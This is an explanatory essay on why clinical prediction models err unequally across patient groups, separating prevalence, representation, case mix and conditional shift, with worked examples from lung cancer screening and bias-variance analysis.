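# Do Differences in How Features Relate to Outcomes Explain Unequal Model Errors Between Patient Groups?

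## Error gaps between patient groups and their possible causes

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient has or will develop a disease. Some are rules that a doctor can apply from memory, such as an age at which screening should start. Others are regression formulas, or neural networks that use hundreds of entries from a patient's record. Doctors and health services use these models to decide whom to screen, refer, treat or admit. Many of the models make more errors for some groups of patients than for others, a difference called an error gap. The usual explanations are that the disease is more common in one group than in another, or that developers built the model on data with too few patients from one group. A less discussed possibility is that patients with the same recorded facts, such as age and smoking history, have different risks depending on their group.

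The US Preventive Services Task Force, which issues national screening guidelines, recommends lung cancer scans for people aged 50 to 80 who have a smoking history of at least 20 pack-years and who still smoke or quit within the past 15 years. (A pack-year is a pack of 20 cigarettes a day for one year.) *Pack-Year Smoking History* (Potter, Xu and colleagues, 2024) applied this rule to 49,703 people with a smoking history in the Southern Community Cohort Study. During follow-up, 1,336 Black and 804 White participants developed lung cancer. Of these patients, 57.6 percent of the Black patients and 74.0 percent of the White patients would have qualified for screening, so the rule missed 42 percent of the cancers in Black patients and 26 percent in White patients.

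The gap reverses among participants who stayed free of lung cancer. The rule correctly excluded 63.6 percent of the Black participants who stayed cancer-free, but only 49.7 percent of the White ones. The published percentages also imply that about 2.7 percent of the excluded people in each group developed lung cancer. The same rule applied to the same people can therefore show a large gap in either direction or no gap, depending on the measure.

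Neither of the usual explanations fits this case well. Lung cancer was only slightly rarer among the Black participants (4.0 percent against 5.0 percent). Two-thirds of the cohort was Black, so a shortage of Black participants in these data can't explain the gap. A shortage in older data is harder to rule out, since Potter and colleagues trace the pack-year criterion to the entry rules of the National Lung Screening Trial, which established the benefit of the scans.

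### How to measure an error gap

Let $X$ be the features, or everything about a patient that the model takes as input. Let $Y$ be the outcome, 1 if the patient has or develops the disease and 0 if not, and let $A$ be the patient's group. A model turns the features into a risk score $f(X)$ between 0 and 1. Doctors need a threshold $\tau$ to act on the score. A patient who scores at or above $\tau$ counts as high risk and gets the scan, referral or operation.

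Choosing the threshold is a medical question. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. A threshold of 10 percent means that surgeons accept up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour they treat that way. Clinicians from different countries considered thresholds from 5 to 40 percent defensible. The error gap between patient groups can be quite different at different thresholds in this range.

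Given a threshold, the two basic measures for group $a$ are

$$\text{sensitivity}_a = P(f(X)\ge\tau \mid Y=1, A=a), \qquad \text{specificity}_a = P(f(X)<\tau \mid Y=0, A=a).$$

Sensitivity, or the true positive rate, is the share of patients with the disease whom the model labels high risk. The false negative rate is the share it misses, or one minus sensitivity. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom the model labels low risk, and the false positive rate is one minus specificity. Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be the same in all groups, and the screening rule meets neither requirement.

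Other measures, such as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), don't use a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91 in the 894 women on whom Van Calster and colleagues tested it. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUROC at 0.91, but no woman would then reach the 10 percent threshold. Two groups can therefore have the same AUROC and very different false negative rates.

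The Brier score is the average of $(f(X)-Y)^2$ over patients, so lower is better. Even the best possible model, which returns the true outcome probability given its inputs, never scores zero in practice, because patients with the same risk can have different outcomes. For a patient whose true risk is $p$, that model's expected squared error is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at a risk of 50 percent and about 0.05 at a risk of 5 percent. This irreducible error is larger in a group with many patients whose risk is near 50 percent.

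Calibration asks whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. Among patients who get a risk of 20 percent, 20 percent should have the outcome, and likewise at every other risk. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026) writes the failure of calibration within a group, in the notation used here, as

$$P(Y=1 \mid f(X)=s, A=a) \neq s \quad \text{for some } s.$$

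A cruder check compares a group's average score with the share of the group that has the outcome. Both checks have a practical weakness, according to the same work. If doctors act on a prediction and the treatment prevents the outcome, an accurate warning looks like a false alarm.

Much of the confusion about error gaps arises because sensitivity and calibration condition on different variables. Sensitivity depends on what features patients with the disease have, while calibration depends on how many patients with given features, or a given score summarising them, have the disease. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) gives the general rule that discrimination (sensitivity, specificity and AUROC) depends on the distribution of $X$ given $Y$, while calibration depends on the distribution of $Y$ given $X$. A difference between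 two groups can change one of these distributions without changing the other.

The size of a gap also depends on how patients are grouped. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) studied a model for detecting enlarged hearts in 223,228 chest X-rays. Accuracy ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across groups based on the usual records, such as patient demographics, and from 0.61 to 0.90 across groups found by an algorithm. Most of the evidence on error gaps concerns race and sex, but a model may do worst in other groups.

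### Four candidate causes

**Prevalence** is the share of a group that has the outcome, $\pi_a = P(Y=1 \mid A=a)$. It enters some measures of error directly. The positive predictive value, the share of high-risk patients who really have the disease, is

$$\text{PPV}_a = \frac{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a}{\pi_a\,\text{TPR}_a + (1-\pi_a)\,\text{FPR}_a},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, give the example of a hospital whose model dates from 2019 and where, by 2023, a disease has become much more common in one group and no more common in another. If the disease still looks the same in each patient who has it, sensitivity and specificity in each group stay exactly where they were. The predictive values move apart. So does plain accuracy, which is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted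 by prevalence.

**Representation** is the number $n_a$ of patients from a group in the training data, and their share $n_a/n$ of the total. A small number makes for noisy estimates. A small share matters for a different reason, which shows up in a pooled model, that is, one that developers train on all groups together and that does not take group membership as an input. Even with unlimited data, the best such a model can do is to return an average over the groups:

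$$P(Y=1\mid X=x) = \sum_a P(Y=1\mid X=x, A=a)\,P(A=a\mid X=x).$$

At each value of the features, the largest group has the most influence on the average risk. If patients with the same features have the same risk in every group, that average is correct for all of them, so a group's small share does not by itself make it less accurate for that group.

Dermatology models are a common clinical example. *Navigating fairness aspects of clinical prediction models* (Chakradeo, Huynh and colleagues, 2025) reports that leading models trained on mostly White patients did much worse on varied skin samples. The paper's other example, the Framingham Offspring score for type 2 diabetes, is less clear-cut. Its developers also worked with mostly White participants, and the score underestimated risk for Black people. But it overestimated risk for White people, and a shortage of Black participants cannot explain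 that error.

**Case-mix difference** means that the groups differ in how often each combination of features occurs, $P(X\mid A=a)\neq P(X\mid A=b)$, though the risk at any given combination may be the same. (Van Amsterdam uses "case-mix" more broadly, for a change in whichever variable is the cause, which in diagnosis is the disease itself.) A made-up example may help show how this produces an error gap, which is less obvious than with prevalence.

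Sensitivity and specificity can differ between two groups even when a model predicts every patient's risk correctly. For example, say that patients in both groups have features that carry either a 5 percent or a 20 percent risk, and that a model predicts these risks exactly and flags patients above a threshold of 10 percent. If the first group has 500 low-risk and 500 high-risk patients, there are 25 cases among the low-risk patients and 100 among the high-risk ones. The model flags 100 of the 125 cases, a sensitivity of 80 percent. If the second group has 800 low-risk and 200 high-risk patients, there are 40 cases of each kind, and sensitivity is 50 percent. Specificity is 54 percent in the first group and 83 percent in the second. The missed cases in the second group were patients with a 5 percent risk, and a better fit to the data would not have put them over the threshold.

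The lung screening rule also has this pattern, with lower sensitivity and higher specificity in the same group, and the smoking data give it some support. *Individual- and Group-Level Disparities Between Racial and Ethnic Groups* (Young, Katki and colleagues, 2025) analysed a national survey in which 60 percent of African American current smokers aged 50 to 80 had fewer than 20 pack-years, against 34 percent of White current smokers. It also calculated the effect of making everyone with the same estimated benefit from screening equally eligible. With a cut-off of 16.2 days of extra life, screening would capture 60 percent of the life that could be gained among African Americans, 54 percent among White people, 35 percent among Asian Americans and 26 percent among Hispanic Americans. The calculation assumes that the model's estimates are accurate for everyone, so these differences come entirely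 from how the estimated benefit is spread within each group.

**Conditional shift**, finally, is a group difference in the risk itself at the same features:

$$P(Y=1\mid X=x, A=a) \neq P(Y=1\mid X=x, A=b) \quad \text{for some } x.$$

The comparison needs overlap, meaning that both groups include patients with the features $x$. For example, *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models* reports that African American people had 1.48 times the hazard of lung cancer death that White people had (95 percent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.87), after adjustment for the other risk factors and 12 other illnesses. *Analysis of Lung Cancer Incidence in Non-Hispanic Black and White Americans* used a mathematical model of how tumours develop, which gave a higher incidence for Black than for White smokers at every age, both for people who smoke 20 cigarettes a day from the age of 20 and for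 those who smoke 40.

The earlier example can show the effect of conditional shift if both groups have 500 patients of each kind but the risks differ between groups. In the first group the risks are still 5 and 20 percent. In the second group, the features that carried a 5 percent risk carry 15 percent. If nine in ten training patients come from the first group, a pooled model gives patients with these features the average risk, 6 percent, which puts them below the threshold in both groups. Sensitivity is 80 percent in the first group and 57 percent in the second (100 of 175 cases). This gap resembles the one from case mix, but the missed patients in the second group had a true risk of 15 percent and belonged above the threshold. A group-aware model, which takes group membership as an input, could identify them. The effect of conditional shift also depends on representation. With equal shares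 of training patients, the average would be 10 percent, right at the threshold. With the shares reversed, it would be 14 percent, and the errors would fall on the first group as unnecessary treatment.

Conditional shift does not always lower sensitivity. If the 1.48-fold hazard meant 1.48 times as many lung cancers at every level of smoking, the share of cases above a fixed pack-year limit would stay the same, although people below the limit would have a higher risk than people with the same smoking history in the other group. Conditional shift widens the sensitivity gap of a fixed rule only if it raises risk proportionally more among people the rule excludes than among those it includes.

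In real data the four causes usually occur together. Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, trained a model on visits to a Boston emergency department to predict whether the hospital would admit the patient. The version without race as an input had a sensitivity of 0.647 for White, 0.535 for Black and 0.489 for Hispanic patients. Admission rates fell in the same order, at 43, 29 and 25 percent, and so did the groups' shares of the data, at 58.5, 22.4 and 8.3 percent. Either prevalence or representation could therefore explain the gaps in sensitivity. Case mix and conditional shift may also contribute, and the ranking of the three groups is not enough to tell which causes are responsible.

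### What "beyond prevalence" means

Conditional shift looks at first like a separate cause from prevalence, but a difference in prevalence is enough to produce it. The reason is Bayes' rule, which in its odds form reads

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \frac{P(x\mid Y=1)}{P(x\mid Y=0)} \times \frac{P(Y=1)}{P(Y=0)}.$$

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds of disease once the doctor has seen the features. The first factor on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often patients with the disease show these features than patients without it. The last factor is the prior odds, which is prevalence expressed as odds.

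An abnormal test result that occurs in 80 percent of patients with a disease and 20 percent of patients without it has a likelihood ratio of 4. In a group where 10 percent have the disease, the prior odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying by 4 gives posterior odds of 4 to 9, a risk of 31 percent. In a group where 20 percent have it, the prior odds are 1 to 4, so the posterior odds are even and the risk is 50 percent. *Predictably unequal* (Paulus and Kent, 2020) applies the same test at a prevalence of 30 percent, where the risk after a positive result is about 63 percent. The test works identically in all three groups and the disease presents in the same way, yet the same result means a different risk in each group, which is conditional shift by the definition above.

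Prevalence alone can make risk differ between groups at the same features. To show that more than prevalence differs, a study must show that the likelihood ratio differs too. In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) use causal graphs to classify group differences and call these two situations label shift and presentation shift. Under label shift, prevalence differs between groups, but patients with the same outcome have the same distribution of features, $P(X\mid Y,A)=P(X\mid Y)$. Under presentation shift, the distribution of features among patients with the same outcome differs between groups, $P(X\mid Y,A)\neq P(X\mid Y)$. In pure presentation shift, prevalence is equal across groups.

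Two hypotheses follow, and data can contradict either of them. The case-mix hypothesis is that the outcome is independent of the group once one knows the features,

$$Y \perp A \mid X,$$

so that nothing separates the groups beyond case mix. The prevalence hypothesis is that the features are independent of the group once one knows the outcome,

$$X \perp A \mid Y,$$

so that nothing separates them beyond prevalence. If the prevalences differ, at least one of the two must be false, as long as the features do not predict the outcome perfectly. Suppose both were true. Then the posterior odds at some $x$ would be the same in the two groups, and so would the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule would force the prior odds to be the same too. A researcher who rejects only the case-mix hypothesis may thus have done no more than rediscover that a disease is more common in one group.

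If a likelihood ratio differs between groups, prevalence can't be the only cause, but a difference in case mix can still explain it. In the made-up example, one group had 500 patients with low-risk features and 500 with high-risk features, and the other had 800 and 200. The high-risk features had a likelihood ratio of 1.75 in the first group and about 2.9 in the second, although the risk at those features was 20 percent in both. The difference in likelihood ratios exactly offset the difference in prevalence. Evidence for a cause beyond prevalence and case mix therefore has to count against both explanations.

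The prevalence hypothesis is sometimes easy to reject. If patients with the disease have the same distribution of features in every group, then a score that uses only those features also has the same distribution among them. A pooled model with a single threshold must then have the same sensitivity in every group, whatever the prevalences are. The lung screening rule uses age, pack-years and years since quitting, but not race. Its sensitivity differed by 16 points between Black and White participants, far more than chance would explain, so prevalence alone cannot account for the gap. The features of the patients with cancer also differed between the groups. Potter and colleagues found a median of 25.3 pack-years among the Black patients and 49.0 among the White ones. For the same reason, the lower admission rates of Black and Hispanic patients in Boston cannot by themselves explain why a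 model without race as an input missed more of their admissions. Sensitivities cannot show whether case mix explains either gap.

A look at the log-odds scale, on which logistic regression works, gives another way to tell the hypotheses apart. Taking logarithms of Bayes' rule for group $a$ gives

$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x,a)}{P(Y=0\mid x,a)} = \log\frac{\pi_a}{1-\pi_a} + \log\frac{P(x\mid Y=1,a)}{P(x\mid Y=0,a)}.$$

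Under pure label shift, the last term is the same in every group, so the groups differ only by a constant. In a regression, they have different intercepts but the same slopes (the weights on the features). If prevalence is 10 percent in one group and 20 percent in another, the constant is 0.81, so the odds of disease are 2.25 times as high in the second group at every value of the features. Under presentation shift, the last term can depend on $x$ differently in each group, so the slopes can differ too. If the case-mix hypothesis holds, neither the intercept nor the slopes differ.

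The association between type 2 diabetes and cardiovascular risk shows a small slope difference between women and men. According to *Independent external validation and head-to-head comparison of guideline-recommended CVD risk prediction models*, the study behind the PREVENT risk equations found that diabetes multiplied the hazard of cardiovascular disease by 2.39 in women and by 2.18 in men. The hazard ratio is thus about 10 percent higher in women. A difference in how common cardiovascular disease is would not produce this gap by itself, at least while the disease is rare enough for hazard ratios and odds ratios to be similar.

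A difference in slopes is good evidence against pure label shift, but equal slopes are weak evidence for it because presentation shift can also leave slopes unchanged. For example, a blood test might read ten units lower in one group, in sick and healthy patients alike. This is presentation shift, since patients with the same outcome have different features. But if the log-odds rise in a straight line with the reading, moving that line sideways is equivalent to moving it up, so a regression shows a different intercept and the same slope. An analyst who saw only the regression might attribute the different intercept to prevalence.

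### Why the recorded features matter

Whether a dataset has conditional shift depends on which features it includes. Paulus and Kent point out that risk, unlike blood pressure, cannot be measured in a single patient. It is the rate of the outcome among similar people, and each choice of features defines "similar" differently.

Suppose that people who have worked with asbestos have a 20 percent risk of some disease and everyone else has a 5 percent risk, regardless of group. Suppose also that 20 percent of the first group and 60 percent of the second have been exposed. If the records omit this exposure, patients with identical records have an 8 percent risk in the first group and a 14 percent risk in the second. Recording the exposure removes this conditional shift and leaves only a case-mix difference. Pfohl and colleagues define their version of conditional shift as arising from an unobserved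 variable that affects the outcome and differs in distribution between the groups.

Adding a feature can also reveal conditional shift. Under pure presentation shift, prevalence is the same in both groups, so a model with no features would give everyone the same risk and be right on average in each group. Conditional shift appears only when the model includes a feature that relates differently to the outcome in each group.

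The screening rule shows something similar with real patients. Among people who did not qualify for screening, Black and White participants had the same rate of lung cancer, about 2.7 percent, so there is no conditional shift between them if qualification is the only feature in the record. In different data, after accounting for smoking, age and other illnesses, African American people had a hazard of lung cancer death about one and a half times that of White people. Both findings can be true. Black people who fall short of the pack-year minimum have probably smoked less than White people who do, and the same cancer rate after less smoking implies a higher risk at equal smoking.

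Pack-years are themselves a questionable feature. They multiply the number of packs a day by the number of years, and so give intensity and duration equal weight, whereas Potter and colleagues cite studies in which duration has the stronger association with lung cancer. Black patients with lung cancer in their cohort had smoked for almost as long as White patients (a median of 43 years against 45) but fewer cigarettes a day (12 against 20). They therefore tried a rule that asks for 20 years of smoking in place of 20 pack-years and keeps the other criteria, with these results:

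| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, 20 pack-years | 57.6% | 74.0% |
| Sensitivity, 20 years of smoking | 85.3% | 82.0% |
| Specificity, 20 pack-years | 63.6% | 49.7% |
| Specificity, 20 years of smoking | 29.3% | 38.5% |
| All participants who qualify, 20 pack-years | 37.3% | 51.5% |
| All participants who qualify, 20 years of smoking | 71.3% | 62.5% |

Replacing one feature closed the gap in sensitivity without any use of race. However, the new rule would send most of the cohort for scans and reverse the gap in specificity, so that Black participants without lung cancer would now have more unnecessary scans than White ones. Any looser rule would also have produced some of the gain in sensitivity. Potter and colleagues respond that many of the apparent false positives are long-term smokers who may yet develop cancer, and that their cohort is at unusually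 high risk. In a second cohort, of Black women, specificity fell only from 86.8 to 71.7 percent. These are fair points about the rule's merits, but the new feature still removed one error gap and reversed another.

Conditional shift depends on the features in the data, so it does not by itself show a biological difference between groups. *Tobacco biomarkers and genetic/epigenetic analysis to investigate ethnic/racial differences* describes a study in Hawaii of 740 lung cancer patients and 1,616 controls. Compared with Japanese men who smoked, the risk of lung cancer was 121 percent greater for Native Hawaiian men who smoked, 53 percent greater for Filipino men and 46 percent greater for White men, after adjustment for lifetime smoking, education and occupation. Genes might contribute to these differences. Other possible causes, which adjusting for lifetime smoking does not remove, are the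 way people inhale, the air in their homes, and errors in what they remember of fifty years of smoking. The difference between women and men in the slope for diabetes could also come from the data, for example if women have more complete records or if studies exclude more men at the outset because they already have heart disease. The recorded outcome can also mislead when it is a proxy label such as the cost of care.

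When doctors read too much into a statistical association, it can affect the care patients receive, as happened with a calculator for births after a caesarean section. The 2007 model estimated a woman's chance of a successful vaginal birth and gave lower chances to African American and Hispanic women with otherwise identical entries. According to Chakradeo and colleagues, its use steered non-White women disproportionately towards further caesareans, although the lower success rates probably reflected income, education and type of insurance, which the calculator did not include. Its developers removed race in 2021.

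## What theory predicts about error gaps

Conditional shift can produce an error gap even when the groups have the same prevalence, representation and case mix. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a short calculation. It compares groups of clinicians whose judgement differs in reliability, and the model's only input is whether the clinician acted on a suspicion. The same arithmetic applies to two groups of patients when a test is more reliable in one group than in the other.

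Suppose the groups are equally large and half the patients in each have the disease. The test is right for 90 percent of patients in group 1 and 60 percent in group 2, whether or not they have the disease. Half of each group then tests positive, so the case mix is the same. In group 1, the risk of disease is 90 percent after a positive result and 10 percent after a negative one. In group 2, the risks are 60 and 40 percent. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 9 in group 1 and 1.5 in group 2.

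A pooled model can at best predict the average risk, which is 75 percent after a positive result and 25 percent after a negative one. With a threshold of 50 percent, its accuracy is 0.9 in group 1 and 0.6 in group 2, and its Brier scores are 0.1125 and 0.2625. A model that gave every patient a risk of 50 percent would have a slightly lower, and therefore better, Brier score in group 2 (0.25). More training patients would not help, because the pooled model already predicts the correct averages.

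A group-aware model can return the true risk in each group. Its Brier scores follow from the formula $p(1-p)$ for irreducible error:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, pooled model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy, group-aware model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Brier score, pooled model | 0.1125 | 0.2625 | 0.15 |
| Brier score, group-aware model | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.15 |

Both groups get better predictions, and neither gap changes. Conditional shift has two effects here. The first is misfit. The pooled model's predicted risks are off by 15 percentage points in both groups, which adds 0.0225 to each Brier score, and including group membership in the model removes this error. The second is unequal irreducible error. The test is less informative for patients in group 2, and only a better test or another feature that is informative for them can fix this.

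The accuracies stay the same only because the threshold is 50 percent. If doctors act at 30 percent, the group-aware model flags everyone in group 2, since even those with a negative test have a 40 percent risk. Sensitivity in group 2 rises from 60 to 100 percent and specificity falls from 60 percent to zero, while both remain at 90 percent in group 1. Group 2 now has the higher sensitivity instead of the lower. Whether correcting misfit changes error rates can therefore depend on the threshold.

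### Noise, bias and variance

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, put the distinction between these effects in a more general form. They split the average error of each group into three parts,

$$\text{error}_a = N_a + B_a + V_a,$$

so that the gap between two groups is the sum of the differences in each part. The noise $N_a$ is the irreducible error that remains when the model takes both the features and the group into account. For the bias $B_a$, imagine training the same kind of model on many different samples of patients. Bias measures how far the average of these models is from the best possible one. The variance $V_a$ measures how much the models differ from their average. This is the form for squared error. False negative and false positive rates split in the same way, but with additional weights on the terms.

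In the example, the noise is 0.09 in group 1 and 0.24 in group 2, the bias is 0.0225 in both, and the variance is zero because the data are unlimited. Conditional shift can thus affect a group's error through both noise and bias, while a small number of patients affects it through variance. Bias has other sources, such as fitting a straight line to a curved relationship.

Chen and colleagues also prove that if the noise differs between groups, no model can close the gap without additional information or extra bias or variance. In the example, to raise group 1's Brier score to 0.24, a model would have to predict a risk of about 51 percent for patients with a positive test, whose true risk is 90 percent. This would make the Brier scores equal without helping anyone in group 2.

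Noise is hard to estimate when there are many features. Chen and colleagues therefore look at how each group's error falls as the training set grows, and fit the curve

$$\text{error}_a(n_a) = \alpha_a n_a^{-\beta_a} + \delta_a.$$

The constant $\delta_a$ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. In census data on income, the gap in false negative rates between women and men fell by 40 percent as the training set grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people. The fitted curves predict remaining gaps of about 4 points in false negative rates and 8 points in false positive rates. These gaps cannot come from variance. But $\delta_a$ contains both noise and any bias that more data doesn't remove, so fitting the curves does not separate noise from the misfit of a pooled model.

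Their medical example is a model that predicts deaths in intensive care from the clinical notes of 25,879 patients at a Boston hospital. Ethnicity was not an input. Neither a group's death rate nor its share of the sample explains its error rate well. Hispanic and Black patients had similar death rates, 10.3 and 10.9 percent, but very different error rates. Hispanic patients had the lowest error rate of the five ethnic groups, although they made up only 3.4 percent of the sample and White patients made up 70.8 percent. Some of the gaps between groups shrank with more training data. Error rates ranged across the groups from 0.12 to 0.30 among cancer patients and from 0.05 to 0.20 among cardiac patients.

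Case mix can also make noise unequal, so these results do not show conditional shift. Suppose that in both of two groups, patients with some features have a 5 percent risk and patients with others have a 20 percent risk. If half of one group and a fifth of the other have the high-risk features, the groups' irreducible Brier scores are 0.104 and 0.070, respectively. The intensive care gaps could have arisen this way, with some groups including a larger share of patients whose survival was uncertain.

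Wang, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Discrimination*, later made a similar distinction between discrimination inherent in the data distribution and discrimination due to decisions in model development. On standard tabular datasets, existing fairness methods were good at removing the discrimination due to model development. When the data had missing values, they still left much room for improvement in handling the discrimination inherent in the data. This fits the example of the unreliable test, since missing entries can make the same features less informative for some patients.

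### How misfit depends on group shares

Misfit was the same in both groups of the example because the groups were equally large. To see what happens otherwise, write $r_a(x)=P(Y=1\mid X=x,A=a)$ for the risk in group $a$ and $w_a(x)=P(A=a\mid X=x)$ for the group's share of the patients with features $x$. If a model returns $m(x)$, the expected squared error for a patient in group $a$ is

$$E\left[(m(x)-Y)^2\mid x,a\right] = r_a(x)\bigl(1-r_a(x)\bigr) + \bigl(m(x)-r_a(x)\bigr)^2.$$

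The first term is the irreducible error and the second is the misfit. (The cross term vanishes because $Y$ equals $r_a(x)$ on average.) Training a pooled model on squared error amounts to minimising the average misfit, $\sum_a w_a(x)(m(x)-r_a(x))^2$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weighted average of the group risks, $m(x)=\sum_a w_a(x)\,r_a(x)$. With two groups, $a$ and $b$, the model's mistake in group $a$ is therefore

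$$m(x)-r_a(x) = \bigl(1-w_a(x)\bigr)\bigl(r_b(x)-r_a(x)\bigr).$$

Squaring this and averaging over the patients in group $a$ gives the group's excess error:

$$\text{excess}_a = E\left[\bigl(1-w_a(X)\bigr)^2\,\bigl(r_a(X)-r_b(X)\bigr)^2 \,\middle|\, A=a\right].$$

Say that the groups have the same case mix and that their risks differ by 20 percentage points at all feature values. For instance, some features might carry a 10 percent risk in the majority and a 30 percent risk in the minority. If the minority is 10 percent of the training data, a pooled model returns 12 percent for these features. That is 2 points too high for the majority and 18 points too low for the minority. The excess Brier score at different shares is as follows:

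| Minority share | Excess error, minority | Excess error, majority | Average over all patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.0392 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 |
| 10% | 0.0324 | 0.0004 | 0.0036 |
| 30% | 0.0196 | 0.0036 | 0.0084 |
| 50% | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

With a 10 percent share, the minority has 81 times the excess error of the majority. The problem barely shows in the average over all patients, so a developer who looks only at overall performance could easily miss it.

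The formula also makes it hard to attribute such a gap to representation or conditional shift alone, because the excess error is a product that depends on both. If the risks are the same in both groups, the excess error is zero whatever the groups' shares, and the minority's only disadvantage is noisier estimates. If the risks differ, the shares determine how much excess error each group has. Collecting more patients in the same proportions does not change this error. Moving to equal shares reduces it for the minority and raises it by a smaller amount for each majority patient.

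Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *To Split or Not to Split*, compare the best model that does not use group membership with the best separate models, judging both by the group that fares worst. Under squared error, with equal case mix and a constant risk difference $d$, leaving out group membership raises the error by $d^2/4$. For a difference of 0.2 this is 0.01, the figure for equal shares in the table. No choice of shares, reweighting of the training data or better algorithm can keep the increase below this figure in both groups. The result assumes unlimited data, and Wang and colleagues add that separate models can do worse in practice if a group has few patients. Chen and colleagues saw this in preliminary tests, where separate models raised the error rates of both groups because each model was trained on fewer people.

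The formula uses a group's share among patients with the same features, which can be very different from its overall share. If a combination of features is nine times as common in a 10 percent minority as in the majority, half the patients who have it belong to the minority. The minority's excess error at those features is then 0.01, instead of the 0.0324 it would be with a 10 percent share. Case mix therefore affects misfit too, and misfit will be greatest for minority patients whose features are typical of the majority.

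A model that fits the pooled data well can still predict poorly for each group. *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions* (2025) gives an example in which the outcome is a strongly curved function of the features in each of two groups, but the weighted average of the two curves is a straight line. A pooled linear regression fits that average perfectly, so checking it against the pooled data would reveal no problem, even though its predictions are wrong for both groups at most feature values.

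*The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) analyses a single linear model used for two groups with different coefficients. The best such model is a compromise between the two sets of coefficients, and the right compromise depends on how the features vary in each group. If developers have to estimate this variation from small samples, they may choose the wrong compromise, which adds more error the further apart the coefficients are. When the groups are similar, it is therefore better to recruit more patients from the group that has more weight in the objective and more variable features. When the groups are very different, the best design moves towards equal numbers. Fallah and colleagues find much the same pattern for logistic regression, which is closer to clinical practice. The error from estimating the variation disappears as the samples grow, unlike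 the misfit in the table.

### Which comparisons account for a gap

The formulas so far take the group risks as given. Pfohl and colleagues use causal graphs to represent why groups differ and derive the error gap to expect in each case. In some graphs, the features influence the outcome, as smoking influences lung cancer. Groups can then differ in case mix (covariate shift), or an unobserved cause can give patients with the same features different risks in different groups (outcome shift). In the other graphs, the disease produces the features, as pneumonia produces a shadow on an X-ray, and groups can differ by label shift or presentation shift. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, give an example of presentation shift in which local referral policies send patients for ultrasound at different stages of the same disease. Complex shift combines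 covariate shift with outcome shift, or label shift with presentation shift.

For each setting, Pfohl and colleagues ask whether a gap disappears once the groups have the same distribution of the features $X$, the outcome $Y$ or the model's score. (In practice, they do this by reweighting patients.) If it does, that variable accounts for the gap. For the best possible models, the answers are:

| Setting | What differs between groups | Accounts for the gap of a pooled model | Accounts for the gap of a group-aware model |
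|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | Case mix | Features or score | Features or score |
| Outcome shift | Risk at the same features | None of the three | Score |
| Label shift | Prevalence | Outcome | Score |
| Presentation shift | Features at the same outcome | None of the three | Score |
| Complex shift | Both of the differences it combines | None of the three | Score |

Under covariate shift, patients with the same features have the same risk and get the same score, so any error gap must come from the groups having different mixes of patients. Under label shift, a pooled model has the same sensitivity and specificity in every group, so only measures that depend on prevalence can differ.

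Adding group membership to the model breaks this equality under label shift. The test from the discussion of Bayes' rule is positive in 80 percent of patients with the disease and 20 percent of those without. If it is used in two equally large groups with prevalences of 10 and 20 percent, a pooled model assigns a risk of 41 percent to everyone who tests positive. With a threshold of 40 percent, it flags all of them, so sensitivity is 80 percent in both groups. A group-aware model assigns positive patients the correct risks of 31 percent in the lower-prevalence group and 50 percent in the other. At the same threshold, sensitivity drops to zero in the lower-prevalence group and stays at 80 percent in the other. The more accurate model therefore creates a sensitivity gap of 80 percentage points, an extreme case of the conflict between calibration and equalized odds.

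In the remaining settings, no form of matching accounts for a pooled model's error gap. In the 90/60 example, 90 percent of patients with a positive test are sick in one group and 60 percent in the other, so a gap remains after matching on the features. A gap also remains after matching on the outcome, because the test finds 90 percent of the sick patients in one group and 60 percent in the other. Matching on the pooled score is the same as matching on the test. Because case mix and prevalence are equal in the two groups, the example fits the definitions of both outcome shift and presentation shift. A hospital could not tell from the data which causal explanation is true, although the two might call for different responses.

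An error gap that remains after matching patients on their features is a sign of conditional shift, but label shift can also leave such a gap. The gap suggests a cause other than a difference in prevalence only if it also remains after matching on the outcome. Even then, this holds only for a model that doesn't use group membership, because a model that does can have such a gap under label shift alone.

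For the best possible group-aware model, the score always accounts for the gap. A patient with a true risk of 30 percent has the same expected error whatever group they belong to. The groups can still differ in how many patients have a risk near 30 percent and how many near zero, and this is why even the best models have unequal errors. The law of total variance makes the point precise for the Brier score:

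$$E\left[r_a(X)\bigl(1-r_a(X)\bigr)\mid A=a\right] = \pi_a(1-\pi_a) - \text{Var}\bigl(r_a(X)\mid A=a\bigr).$$

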